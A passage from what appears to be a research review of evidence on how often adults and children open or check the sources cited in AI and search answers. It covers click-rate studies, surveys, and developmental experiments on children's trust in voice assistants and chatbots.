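An experiment in early 2026 gives better evidence that the summaries themselves reduce clicking. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used a browser extension to hide Google's AI summaries from randomly chosen participants. PPC Land reports the results from a revised version of the paper. The main comparison involved 770 US adults who each used Chrome on a computer for two weeks.

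On searches that would normally produce a summary, people visited outside websites from ordinary results 0.37 times per search when the summary was shown and 0.62 times when an extension hid it. Hiding the summary also reduced the share of searches that led to no outside website from 73% to 54%. On searches that produced no summary anyway, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the extension changed nothing else.

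People were just as satisfied with Google whether or not they saw the summaries, and they rated the quality of the information about the same. Over 95% said they hadn't noticed a change in their searches or weren't sure whether they had. So people who read fewer web pages because of a summary apparently don't feel they missed anything.

Google has argued that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. Agarwal and Sen found no meaningful difference between the groups in how often people went back to the results, how often they left a page within ten seconds, or how long they stayed.

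The experiment measured visits to websites in general, not how often people opened a cited page to check a particular claim, so it can't replace Pew's 1%. More recent click rates from the marketing agency Seer Interactive can't replace it either, because they cover the websites of the agency's clients, not all the sources in a summary. Those rates rose from 1.3% in December 2025 to 2.4% in February 2026, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews CTR shows early signs of recovery*.

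### ChatGPT sessions

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) tracked US households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025, while OpenAI was extending web search to all ChatGPT users. A visit to an outside website accompanied 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches.

This comparison may understate ChatGPT users' interest in sources. A session is roughly one conversation, and many ChatGPT answers contain no links. Shi and colleagues couldn't see what people had asked or what ChatGPT had answered, so they can't say how often people clicked when there was a link. When they compared sessions that took place amid similar kinds of browsing, the gap barely changed.

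They also report that 74.4% of households that used ChatGPT never visited a website from it in ten months, compared with 9.6% of households that used Google. Most of the 74.4% could reflect light use rather than a habit of ignoring sources. The average household had only about seven ChatGPT sessions, compared with about 210 Google searches. If every household had seven sessions and a 5.4% chance of clicking in each one, about two thirds would still have had no visits.

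A visit to an outside website accompanied 31.1% of Google searches in Shi and colleagues' records, about twice the highest rate in Pew's. This suggests that Pew missed many clicks, although the records differ in several ways. For example, Shi and colleagues studied only desktop computers, and Pew looked only at the next thing a person did. Even if Pew missed half the clicks on links in summaries, the true rate would be only about 2%.

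People who use AI for scientific research don't click much either. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) analyzes how people used Asta, which writes reports based on scientific papers. The average click-through rate was 5.5% for reports that a language model rated as high quality and 3.8% for those it rated as low quality. If people clicked mainly because they doubted a report, the lower-rated reports should have attracted more clicks. Perhaps the higher-rated reports cited more interesting papers.

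### What people say they do

Surveys give much higher figures, with one apparent exception. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 4% of people surveyed in 27 markets said they always or often click through from an AI chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media.

The 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, and only 9% used chatbots for news. This suggests that about 44% of those who did say they always or often click through. Because both numbers are rounded, the share could be from 37% to 53%.

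Among chatbot users who click through, 51% said they wanted more detail, compared with about 60% of people who click through from search engines or social media. Chatbot users were more likely than the other two groups to say they wanted to verify the news or find out more about its source. But they may be better than most people at judging sources, since 18% of people who follow the news most intensively use chatbots for it, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day.

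Warren and colleagues found an even higher figure in a May 2025 survey, conducted before their screenshot experiment. Of 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month, 94.7% said they verified its answers some of the time, 1.4% said they always did, and 3.9% said they never did.

The question set a low bar for checking. It covered seven methods, including looking for more information online, reviewing the AI's sources and discussing the topic with a friend, so the 94.7% presumably includes people who did no more than occasionally ask a friend about an answer. Looking online and reviewing the AI's sources were among the most common methods, but the same people were split on whether they assume AI answers are accurate until proven otherwise. Their average answer was 3.10 on a five-point scale, close to the midpoint.

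Although 81% of respondents said they had received false or inaccurate answers from AI in the past 30 days, 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate the accuracy of AI answers. The survey didn't test whether they could. The researchers screened out 1,586 people who rarely or never use AI, a group the experiment also excluded.

The research company Ipsos asked people in the UK what they would do with the links in an AI answer. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports the results for the publishers' trade body that commissioned the study. Only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI summary and 37% for Google's AI Mode.

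Publishers lose money when readers don't visit their websites, so they have an interest in showing that AI keeps readers away. Reeves concludes that habitual use makes people less likely to leave the AI for other websites. Roughly a quarter of people who used AI Mode about once a month finished their search without leaving it, compared with almost 40% of daily users. But people who want quick answers may use AI Mode more often, in which case the habit isn't the cause.

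### Why the figures disagree

The table shows what each figure is a share of. The first three rows come from records of what people did, and the rest from what people said.

| Source | Share of what | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Visits to Google results with an AI summary | Clicking one of the first three links in the summary | 1% |
| Shi and colleagues | ChatGPT sessions, with or without a web search | Visiting any outside website from ChatGPT | 5.4% |
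| Shi and colleagues | Households that used ChatGPT | Making at least one such visit in ten months | 25.6% |
| Reuters Institute | Everyone surveyed in 27 markets | Always or often clicking through from a chatbot to a news source | 4% |
| Reuters Institute | People who used chatbots for news | The same | About 44%, by division |
| Reeves | ChatGPT users in the UK | Being willing to click at least one media link in an answer | 26% |
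| Warren and colleagues | US adults who used AI at least monthly | Verifying answers some of the time, by any of seven methods | 94.7% |

The largest difference is between counting visits and counting people. In Pew's records, 58% of the 900 adults saw at least one AI summary during the month. If about 16,400 visits included a summary, they saw an average of 31 each. Someone who clicked a link in 1% of them would open a cited source about once every three months. That person almost never checks AI answers but could truthfully say in a survey that they sometimes do.

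The results of the two surveys that covered the UK depend heavily on who was counted and what was asked. The Reuters Institute found that 1% of people there always or often click through from chatbots, but this is a share of everyone surveyed, including people who never use a chatbot for news. Ipsos found that 26% of ChatGPT users would click a link, which counts people willing to click once, not just those who click often.

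People may also overstate how often they check. The Reuters Institute warns that people tend to forget small actions and may feel that checking is the responsible answer. None of these studies compared the same people's survey answers with their browsing records, so they can't show how much of the gap is exaggeration.

The records are a better measure of how often people open sources, though the surveys are better evidence that many people think checking is worthwhile. The 12 students in the pilot also rarely clicked, even when their task was to judge accuracy.

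### What a click doesn't show

Readers can learn from a link without opening it. If an answer about a medicine cites a national health service, a reader who sees the name gets some idea of where the claim may come from. If it cites a shop that sells the medicine, the reader may become suspicious. Browsing records would show no click in either case.

Trust doesn't predict clicking in a simple way either. In the Ipsos study, about a third of users saw no need to click on a source they completely distrusted, and about a third saw no need if they completely trusted it. Someone who distrusts a source may prefer to look elsewhere or ignore the answer. This is a problem for the theory, described by Ding and colleagues, that people check more when they trust less. The theory may hold for people with moderate doubts but not for those who have already made up their minds.

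Click counts also leave out other ways of checking. If someone doubted a summary and searched again, Pew's records would count them as continuing to search Google, the same as someone who had moved on to a new question. The 1% therefore measures how often people open cited sources, and the share of answers they verify must be higher.

People click some links for reasons other than checking a claim. Half of the chatbot users who click through to news want more detail, and ChatGPT users often go to websites with tools they can use.

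Not clicking on a source is often reasonable. Few people need to open a page to confirm that an octopus has three hearts, and nobody has time to check everything. The low click rates matter most when an answer is wrong and the reader has no other way to notice, but these records don't show which answers were wrong.

### Adults with limited media literacy

Most of this evidence describes adults in general or regular AI users. *When the source is a bot* (Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari, 2026), a study from the Technion, a university in Israel, looks more closely at how people of different educational backgrounds judge AI answers. In the summer of 2023, the researchers watched 30 adults look up everyday scientific questions. Twenty were undergraduates and ten had finished their education at high school. Each used both Google and Bing Chat, an early Microsoft chatbot that cited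 web pages.

In one task, participants had to advise a friend with little money who was thinking of buying an expensive juice diet that promised better health. They then chose a second topic, such as Ritalin for children or radiation from internet routers, and were interviewed about how they had decided what to believe.

With Google, every participant consulted at least three sources, and 23 went to official ones such as healthcare providers, even when these weren't the first results. With Bing Chat, half opened the cited sources to see whether the chatbot had summarized them correctly, but they didn't investigate whether the sources themselves were reliable. Such a check can catch a false citation but misses errors that the chatbot accurately repeats from an unreliable page.

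Twelve participants said they judged the chatbot by the kinds of sources it cited. One physiotherapy student distrusted it because it cited poor ones. A source's name can therefore help readers who don't click on it, but only if they know which names to trust.

Twelve participants also trusted the chatbot because they saw machines as more objective than people. One, who was unemployed and had a high school education, said, "This technology knows everything. What do I know compared to it?" Another participant with a high school education said it had never occurred to them to open the sources. But a social work student said she had "just really trusted it", so this attitude wasn't limited to people without a university education.

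All the participants asked the chatbot at least two questions, but none asked about the expertise of its sources or why it had chosen them, although the researchers had shown them beforehand that they could. But 33% of people who use chatbots for news told the Reuters Institute that they ask the chatbot whether a news source is reliable. The difference may reflect three years of experience with chatbots, the kind of people who use them for news, or the gap between what people do and what they say they do.

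Opening a good source didn't always help. A medical secretary with a high school education read on an official healthcare website that doctors in America recommended Ritalin for children as young as four. She refused to believe it, then asked Bing Chat about the drug's side effects and used the answer to support her original view. Sixteen participants looked for or favored information that confirmed what they already believed, with both tools. A provenance cue can show such readers where a claim comes from, but they may still reject the claim because they dislike it.

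The study shows that people can be careful with search results and much less careful with a chatbot. It can't show whether education makes a difference, because the researchers chose small groups to get a varied sample, not to compare them. Most participants had little experience with AI, and all of them knew someone was watching. In ordinary use, probably far fewer than half would open a source while researching such questions.

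There is little evidence on older adults, people who read with difficulty, or people reading in a second language. The oldest participants in the Technion study were in their thirties. *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation* (Simmich, 2025) describes an experiment in which 97 adults in Queensland, Australia, aged 18 to 83, looked up health services using either Microsoft's Copilot or Google. Overall accuracy was similar, at 68% with Copilot and 66% with Google. But the participants rated their basic computer skills at 8.2 out of 9, and about 62% had a university degree.

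One task concerned Hamid, a fictional wheelchair user who struggled with English and needed a phone number to ask about an allowance. Of those who answered, 64% of the Copilot group and 79% of the Google group gave a correct number, though the difference could be due to chance. Nobody in the experiment reported speaking English less than "well", so the results show how well fluent speakers can find help for someone like Hamid, but not how he would manage with an AI answer himself.

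In the Ipsos study, only 8% of people aged 55 or over said they would definitely need to click on a media link, compared with 15% of those aged 18 to 24 and a fifth of those aged about 25 to 35. Reeves suggests that people in the 25 to 35 group grew up with search engines and learned to look for sources. That is plausible, but older people used ChatGPT much less, so many may have been answering about something they rarely see. People who say they don't need to click may also still be able to judge the answer.

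Some people use chatbots because they find the original sources hard to read, which also makes those sources hard to check. Among people who use chatbots for news, 33% told the Reuters Institute that they use them to translate news into their preferred language, and 30% to make it easier to understand. Many of them can presumably read the original with some effort, but those who can't would gain little from opening it.

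## Developmental experiments on whom children believe

Young children tend to believe some informants over others, for instance those who have been right before. Psychologists call this selective trust. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which two informants disagree. In some recent versions, one of the informants is a device.

### Two informants who disagree

In a typical experiment, a child watches two strangers name familiar objects. One calls a toy car a car, and the other calls it a shirt. Then they turn to an object the child has never seen. One calls it a dax and the other calls it a wug.

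Researchers ask the child up to three questions. Before she hears the new names, they may ask which stranger she would like to ask about the object. Afterwards they ask her what the object is called, which shows whose answer she accepts. They may also ask which stranger was better at naming things.

*How Children Learn From Others* (Sobel and Finiasz, 2020) combined 63 papers that used these questions to study how 6,525 children, mostly aged 2 to 5, learn words. Older children were better than younger ones at saying whom to ask and who had been good at naming, but no better at accepting the name given by the more reliable speaker. So a two-year-old may learn a word from the more reliable speaker before she can say whom to ask next time. When two people gave conflicting names for a new object, children under 4 chose at close to chance, but they did better when only one person named it.

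Children also consider what an informant is good at. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe an experiment in which one person was good at naming toys and another at fixing them. Children went to the first to learn what a toy was called and to the second for a repair, and similar studies found that children choose this way from age 3. But young children also expect nice people to be knowledgeable, so they may sometimes follow a simpler rule than matching the person to the task. According to Miosga et al. (2020), children generally prefer to learn from adults but turn to other children to learn about toys or when the adult has been less reliable.

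In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* (Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch, 2014), 96 four- and five-year-olds also preferred to believe a confident speaker over a hesitant one. When the confident speaker had been wrong before and the hesitant one right, the older children were more likely to believe the hesitant one. If children respond to machines in the same way, an assistant that begins "I'm not sure, but" could lose a four-year-old's trust even when it is right.

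### A device in place of a person

Guerrero, Sebastián-Enesco and colleagues (2020), in *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?*, tested whether children and adults would believe a teacher or the internet. They gave a booklet of six questions, such as how many eyes a jellyfish has, to 57 seven-year-olds and 57 ten-year-olds at a Spanish school, and to 57 undergraduates. Each question had two answers, one beside a photo of the participants' own science teacher and one beside a picture of Google's home page. On the first two questions, the seven-year-olds had no clear preference, while the ten-year-olds chose the teacher's answer about 66% of the time and the adults about 63%.

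One source then made an obvious mistake, giving the sound a dog makes as "cratting". Nearly everyone picked "barking" instead, but they didn't trust the source less afterwards. Some ten-year-olds even trusted it more. Of the 11 whose preferred source had just been wrong, 10 chose it again on the next question, compared with 4 of the 11 whose preferred source had been right.

Guerrero and colleagues struggled to explain this. The groups were tiny, so the result may be due to chance, and some children may have taken "cratting" as a joke. Children could also ignore the sources in the booklet and pick whichever answer sounded better.

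Younger children in the United States preferred the voice assistant. *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants, Teachers, and Peers?* (Haber, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments run over Zoom with 310 children aged 4 to 6. Each child chose between a person and the voice assistant the child knew best (Alexa, Siri or Google Home). The person was "a child like you" for 143 children and a teacher from their school for the other 167.

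The children said whom they would ask about five science topics, then heard two explanations of each. For how fish breathe underwater, one explanation was that gills take in water and oxygen enters the blood. The other was the circular explanation that fish breathe under the water and don't live on land. For half of the children, the assistant always gave the circular explanation.

Most children preferred to ask the assistant and preferred its explanations, whether the alternative was a peer or a teacher. They tended to side with the assistant over the peer even when its explanations were circular. Haber and colleagues conclude that children seem to ignore the quality of an assistant's explanations, but their second experiment only partly supports this. Children were more likely to side with the assistant over the teacher if they had heard it give the better explanations. When the teacher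 gave the better ones, children split about evenly on who was better at answering science questions.

The comparison also favored the assistant because children already knew the device, while the teacher and the peer were only pictures. Haber and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance. The experimenter measured trust by asking whether children "liked" what the assistant or the person had said, but a child can like an answer without believing it. The experimenter also read both explanations aloud, so children didn't hear the assistant's explanation in its own voice.

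Other evidence suggests that young children can be less forgiving of mistakes by machines than by people. *Living in a digital ecology* reports that 3- and 4-year-olds distrusted voice assistants and robots that had made mistakes but generally trusted humans, even inaccurate ones.

Older children also often choose devices, though perhaps not because they trust them most. Goldstein, Gattei and Calero (2026), in *Children's learning preferences for platforms and human informants*, interviewed 123 fourth- and fifth-graders about how they would learn how earthquakes form and what the made-up word "blicket" means. The children chose platforms, which included books as well as Google, in 74% of their answers. Digital sources alone made up about 65%, teachers and others from school 14%, and family or friends 12%.

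Children who chose a person rated their trust in the answer at an average of 6.1 out of 7, compared with 5.1 among those who chose a platform, but they rated their source as slightly less knowledgeable. Each child rated only the source they had chosen, so these figures don't show that any one child trusted people more than Google. The choices were also hypothetical, and a child who said she would ask a teacher might still look it up on a phone at home.

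What children hear about a machine can affect whether they learn from it. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, showed 287 children aged 6 to 9 pictures of robots that differed only in color. They said one robot could understand and remember things, another could feel happiness or love, and another could feel hunger or pain. Children trusted the robot that could understand things over the other two for facts, but they didn't prefer it to the robot with emotions for social matters. These distinctions emerged between ages 7 and 8 and grew stronger with age.

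That is encouraging for provenance cues, because it suggests that children of about 8 can use a short description to decide what a machine is good for. But the researchers supplied accurate descriptions of imaginary robots, and a real assistant's abilities are harder to sum up.

### Checking more after false claims

A child's choice between two informants doesn't show whether the child would check what either one says. *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims* (Orticio, Meyer and Kidd, 2024) measured checking directly in two experiments with 122 children aged 4 to 7.

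In the first, 60 children judged whether 12 statements about animals in an e-book were right or wrong. For half of the children, every statement was true. For the others, four statements appeared beside accurate pictures but were plainly false, such as that zebras have red and green stripes.

The next chapter showed 20 aliens called zorpies, all wearing dark glasses, and included the claim that every zorpie had exactly three eyes. A child could tap a zorpie to remove its glasses, which always revealed three eyes. After each tap, the child accepted the claim, rejected it or checked another zorpie.

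Children who had encountered false statements checked 6.63 zorpies on average, compared with 2.17 for those who had encountered only true ones. Some children checked all 20, which raised the average. On a measure less affected by these children, the difference was about one zorpie, with a plausible range of one to two. The effect remained when the researchers counted at most eight checks per child.

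The second experiment presented the statements as search results, each read by a different voice, and varied the share of false ones from 0% to 80%. Children who had heard more false statements tended to check more zorpies. They were responding to the quality of the information as a whole, since no single speaker had given them reason to doubt. Their doubt about the animal statements also carried over to the aliens.

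Extra checking would have helped if the claim had been false. Suppose two of the 20 zorpies had a different number of eyes. A child who checked two at random would have a 19% chance of finding at least one of them, while a child who checked seven would have a 59% chance. Orticio and colleagues ran simulations with the children's actual numbers of checks and found that those who had encountered false statements would have caught more errors. The false statements did not make most children cynical, since 115 of the 122 still accepted the true claim about zorpies.

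The children who checked least had met only true statements. This was sensible, but it is a problem when an AI system is nearly always right, because children then have little reason to check it. Suppose an assistant gets 5% of its answers wrong and a child recognizes a quarter of those mistakes. In 80 answers, she would meet four mistakes and notice one. The other three would look like correct answers to her, and she would probably learn that checking is a waste of time.

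The experiments don't test this case directly. Among the groups given false statements, the lowest error rate was 20%. The mistakes were also obvious, and one tap revealed the truth. Opening a web page and finding the right sentence takes much more effort. Scientific American's *Four-Year-Olds Respond to Misinformation by Exercising Instinctive Skepticism Muscles* quotes Judith Danovitch, a psychologist who wasn't involved, as saying that "it has yet to be seen whether these effects last" or extend to other subjects.

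These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Guerrero and colleagues, whose participants didn't lose trust in a source that made a mistake. Those participants saw only one mistake and had no way to check anything. A child might also keep using a source after it has been wrong but check it more often.

### Whether older children trust machines more

Some studies find that children prefer machines more as they get older, while others find the opposite. The table shows how preferences changed with age in studies where children had to choose.

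| Study | Ages | Choice | Change with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girouard-Hallam | 4 to 8 | Google or a teacher, for stable and changing facts | Towards Google |
| Girouard-Hallam | 7 to 10 | Google or a teacher, for recent events | Towards Google for today's events, no change for yesterday's |
| Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch | 4 to 5 and 7 to 8 | A voice assistant or a person | Towards the assistant for facts, towards the person for personal information |
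| Haber and colleagues | 4 to 6 | A voice assistant or a teacher, for science | Towards the teacher |
| Guerrero and colleagues | 7 and 10 | The internet or their own teacher, for science | No clear change |
| Goldstein and colleagues | Fourth and fifth grade | Any source, for learning something new | No clear change |

The first two rows come from Girouard-Hallam's doctoral dissertation, *Children's beliefs about search engines* (2024). The third comes from Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022), who studied a voice assistant that children had never seen before.

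The kind of question explains part of the disagreement. A seven-year-old who chooses a machine for a fact and a person for someone's private details has become better at matching the source to the question. Younger children find this harder. *Phone a Friend or Ask Alexa?* (Streble, Gregg and colleagues, 2020) found that they were more likely to trust the device's answers about personal facts and showed no preference between sources for stable facts.

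The choice of human informant also matters. Guerrero and colleagues used a photo of a teacher the children knew, whereas Haber and colleagues used a picture to represent a teacher at the child's school. Four-year-olds may have little experience of teachers, so the six-year-olds' shift towards the teacher could reflect what they had learned about school rather than doubts about Alexa.

Children can become more likely to choose a machine over a person even as they believe the machine less. Suppose a six-year-old would rate both Google and an adult stranger 9 out of 10 for accuracy, and at ten would rate Google 7 and the stranger 5. She has become more skeptical of Google but more likely to choose it. Real children may follow this pattern. In a review of earlier work, Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2024), in *Can we Google That?*, report that most 6- to 10-year-olds call the internet accurate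 when asked directly, but that this belief weakens with age. Children in this age group also prefer the internet and internet-based devices to people, according to the review, and their skepticism of people grows too.

MIT Technology Review's *Why kids don't trust Alexa* describes research by Silvia Lovato of Northwestern University, who found that children also tested voice assistants themselves by asking about fantasy creatures such as unicorns. The assistants often replied "I don't know". This was arguably a polite way to avoid spoiling the fun, but it looked like ignorance to the children and made the assistants seem less trustworthy.

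The studies suggest that children become choosier with age, at least about which questions a machine can answer. They don't show that older children are generally more trusting or more skeptical. They also can't separate the effects of age from those of growing up with different devices, because each study compared children of different ages instead of following the same children over time.

### Several origins in one voice

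All of the studies in the table have a child choose between whole informants, but an AI answer delivers claims with several origins in one voice. A child who hears the octopus answer hears one informant make four claims, so she can't choose to believe the web page over the model's memory.

The child may well judge that informant as a whole. According to *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience in Children's Use of Majority Information*, young children may often judge what they hear more by their view of the informant than by the quality of the information. If so, a child who already knows that octopuses have three hearts could take that correct sentence as a reason to believe the weaker claim about dreams. The results of Orticio and colleagues also suggest this, since children in that study applied what they had learned about one set of claims to an unrelated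 set.

The experiments also present children with conflicting answers, which an assistant seldom does. When two people disagree about a name, at least one of them must be wrong, but a single fluent answer gives no such warning. And a forced choice can't show how much a child believes the source she picks. She may pick Alexa because the other answer sounded silly, or because she had to pick someone.

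Written answers also remove clues about the writer. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Why Children Are Susceptible to Online Misinformation* (2024) points out that children are good at judging the credentials of people around them but can't do this with text detached from its writer. Even teenagers may not act on the mistakes they notice. In *Trust issues*, some adolescents could identify which of two web pages was inaccurate but didn't choose the accurate one more often than chance. They may not have been thinking about overall accuracy, in which case a reminder might help.

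Naming the source of each claim could restore some of the information children are missing. A child who takes a broken toy to the person who fixes toys might also give more weight to "scientists who study octopuses found" than to "I worked this out myself". This is a reasonable guess, but none of these experiments tested it. The child would have to understand that the two phrases refer to different sources, even though the same voice spoke both. Classroom studies with chatbots are closer to everyday use.

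### Where children think devices get information

To understand such phrases, a child needs some idea of where a device gets its information. Goldstein and colleagues cite research showing that 4- to 6-year-olds readily recognize that tablets and smartphones are for playing games, taking pictures or watching films, but often don't see them as sources of information. Children's understanding of the internet improves greatly between ages 7 and 10 and continues to develop until about 12.

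In *Can we Google That?*, a study run between 2021 and 2024, Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch asked 205 children aged 4 to 12 whether the internet, Google and Alexa could answer various questions. With age, children became more likely to say that these sources could answer questions about celebrities and the near future, such as Sunday's weather, and less likely to say so about a friend's birthday or the winner of a film award in ten years' time. Children under 6 were divided on most of the questions but confident in their answers.

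The youngest children's understanding may be weaker than these results suggest. The researchers excluded 14 children who couldn't match the sources to simple descriptions, and 11 of them were aged 4 or 5.

Older children's understanding also had gaps. The oldest children thought the internet was more likely than Google or Alexa to have information about ordinary people. They may have understood that a search doesn't find everything online, or they may not have seen Google and Alexa as ways of reaching the internet. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch describe an earlier study in which some middle schoolers drew Google as a group of people feeding answers into a computer.

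A child with that picture in mind would think that every answer came from a person, and wouldn't expect a sentence that no person wrote and no page contains. A child can also know some of a device's limits, such as that Alexa can't tell you a friend's birthday, without knowing that an assistant can compose a claim itself.

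## Studies of children using AI answers

Several research teams have given children a working chatbot and recorded how they used it. The children often accepted poor answers and seldom asked for better ones, but these studies provide much less evidence about the effect of provenance cues. Researchers could test this directly by showing some children an AI answer with links and others the same answer without them, but such experiments are hard to find, and there may be none with children.

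### References, labels and warnings

One example suggests that children, like adults, can trust references without checking them. *AI just keeps guessing* (Dangol, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research by Solyst and colleagues in which students trusted a list of scientific papers that an AI system had made up, with plausible titles and dates. The example doesn't show how much the references added to the students' trust, but anyone who looked for the papers would have found that they didn't exist.

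The closest experiment to a test of provenance cues used labels for AI-generated content. In *See, trust, and interact* (2026), Chen, Lai and colleagues randomly assigned 60 students at a high school in Henan, China, to three groups and studied their responses to AI-generated news and comments. One group saw no indication that AI was involved, and the other two saw different disclosure labels. These labels cover a whole item, so even a large effect on trust wouldn't show whether citations help.

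A larger classroom experiment tested a warning that a computer tutor might be wrong. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) reports results for 252 students aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo, who solved pairs of linear equations with hints from a cartoon fox called Maddox. Some students saw a warning that Maddox could make mistakes, with a request to read carefully and think critically about the guidance. The others saw only a request to read carefully. Maddox's hints were the same for everyone and contained no errors.

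Students who saw the warning asked for an average of 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 in the other group. Both groups made about the same number of errors and took about the same amount of time.

This result is strange if the warning made students doubt Maddox, because the extra hints also came from Maddox. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that students may have wanted the guidance clarified or may have become less sure of themselves. The instruction to think critically could also have caused the difference, since only one group received it. The evidence is fairly weak, because the researchers tested three outcomes and the result for hints (p = 0.02) would narrowly miss significance after a standard correction for multiple tests. Maddox never made a mistake, so the experiment can't show whether a warning helps students catch one.

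### Science problems with ChatGPT

The best evidence on how well children judge AI answers comes from France. In *Investigating Middle School Students' Question-Asking and Answer-Evaluation Skills When Using ChatGPT* (2025), Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues gave 63 students aged 14 and 15 an hour to solve six science problems with ChatGPT.

Some of the information needed to solve each problem was in a picture, so students who typed in only the text left out something ChatGPT needed. Each problem also came with a suggested question for ChatGPT; half of these were good, and half omitted essential context. Students could use the suggestion or write their own question, and could ask as many more as they liked. They rated every answer they got, then explained the solution in their own words.

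The researchers measured students' judgement with a score called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of good answers accepted) − z(share of poor answers accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A score of zero means someone accepts good and poor answers equally often. A student who accepted 80% of the good answers and 30% of the poor ones would score about 1.4.

The students averaged 0.07. A student with that score who accepted 70% of the poor answers would accept only about 72% of the good ones. The students did little better with the suggested questions, averaging 0.19, and neither average differed significantly from zero. Scores varied widely between students, though some of that variation is probably noise because each student rated only a few answers.

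After a poor answer, students asked a follow-up or reworded their question only 8% of the time. Similarly, few of the UK children Ofcom interviewed questioned AI's accuracy.

On average, students solved 51% of the problems. Abdelghani and colleagues call this "chance-level", which is misleading because students had to write an explanation and would have got far fewer right by guessing. The study also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether ChatGPT helped students learn. More usefully, the researchers point out that ChatGPT could have provided what students needed for every problem if they had asked it good questions.

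A "poor" answer in this study could still be true. For a problem about fossils, a good answer had to say that the oldest ones were in the deepest layer. One poor answer said that the layer with the oldest fossils was generally several meters down, or even tens of meters, depending on the fossils' age and the area's geological history. Adding a link wouldn't fix this answer, because a geology page could fully support the sentence without solving the student's problem.

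Students accepted poor answers even on subjects they felt confident about. Those who said they knew more about generative AI, and had used it more, were slightly worse at judging its answers (a correlation of −0.30, with borderline statistical significance). Familiarity may make students overconfident, but the study can't show that it caused their poor judgement.

### Asking what they already know

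Some children test a chatbot before trusting it. Vahedian Movahed and Martin (2025), in *Ask Me Anything*, studied 63 children at a US public school, 23 of them in first grade and the rest in sixth to eighth. The children spent three to ten minutes in small groups with a chatbot that answered questions only about astronomy, dinosaurs and sneakers.

Shandra, a seventh-grader, asked the AI several questions she already knew the answers to, such as how big a T. rex is. When it got them right, she decided it was reliable. This is a sensible way to begin, and it would be expected from experiments on selective trust.

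Asking a chatbot a few questions the student can already answer is a weak test. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time has about an even chance of getting three questions in a row right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The facts a seventh-grader knows are also likely to be common ones, which models rarely get wrong, but she would need the chatbot for facts she doesn't know.

The test also depends on the child being right. Shandra asked which dinosaur can fly and how big a pterodactyl is. Pterodactyls were flying reptiles but not dinosaurs, so if she expected the chatbot to answer "pterodactyl" to the first question, a wrong answer would have passed her test.

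Knowing a subject well does seem to help. Dangol and colleagues cite research in which children who knew a lot about Pokémon or Star Wars readily noticed ChatGPT's mistakes about them. The French students' confidence didn't help them in the same way, perhaps because students can feel confident about a subject without knowing it well. A false fact about a favorite character is also easier to spot than an accurate answer that doesn't address the question.

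Another seventh-grader, Sophia, asked the chatbot for its favorite shoe brand. It replied that its "personal favorite is Nike", and she was excited that they had the same taste. No source could support the chatbot's claim, because it doesn't wear shoes. Sophia also said she would share a secret with it.

A survey asked 31 of the children how the chatbot worked. Of their 32 choices other than "not sure", 24 were that it was a smart program that learned from questions and answers, and the other eight involved searching the internet. Vahedian Movahed and Martin count all 32 as partly correct. But the chatbot they describe passed each question straight to an OpenAI language model with no web search, so its answers were generated, not retrieved as those eight choices described.

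The study was exploratory, and the model dates from 2023 or earlier. Adults helped the children use the chatbot and typed questions for the first-graders who struggled. Children may behave differently alone at home.

### Building a trustworthy chatbot

Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues studied what children think makes a chatbot trustworthy by having them build chatbots. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes workshops in which 115 US students from second grade to high school made 119 chatbots.

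Students wrote each chatbot's purpose, personality and rules, then set its traits, including confidence and transparency, to low, medium or high. A chatbot with high confidence stated answers outright, while one with low confidence began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but". A chatbot with high transparency gave its limits, data sources and any uncertainty without being asked, so this setting is partly a cue about where its answers come from.

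The table shows the average settings, where 1 is low, 2 is medium (the default) and 3 is high.

| Trait | Second and third grade (44 chatbots) | Ages 10 to 13 (58 chatbots) | Ages 14 to 18 (17 chatbots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 2.68 | 2.62 | 2.29 |
| Transparency | 2.18 | 2.28 | 2.59 |
| Formality | 2.18 | 1.90 | 2.29 |

High school students chose significantly less confidence and more transparency for their chatbots than either younger group did. But the youngest students attended a three-week summer program, the middle group a two-day camp and the high school students a six-week online course, so differences in teaching may explain some of the gap. Ozturk and colleagues call the age comparisons exploratory for this reason. The analysis also counts chatbots instead of students, and the 24 students in the middle group built 58 of them.

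Of the middle group's 34 hobby chatbots, 10 were jokes meant to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One student turned such a chatbot's confidence "way up" because it had to sound sure even when it was wrong. But the jokes don't explain the age difference, because the difference was larger among chatbots for schoolwork, where average confidence was 2.69 for the middle group and 2.13 for the high school students.

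One student who had built both a joke chatbot and a serious one called them "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do pretty well". That is a reasonable use of the word, since trusting something can mean expecting it to do its job. High school students more often said that a chatbot had to admit its limits to be trustworthy. According to a teacher, the youngest students couldn't trust a character from a class story because he had eaten a whole picnic.

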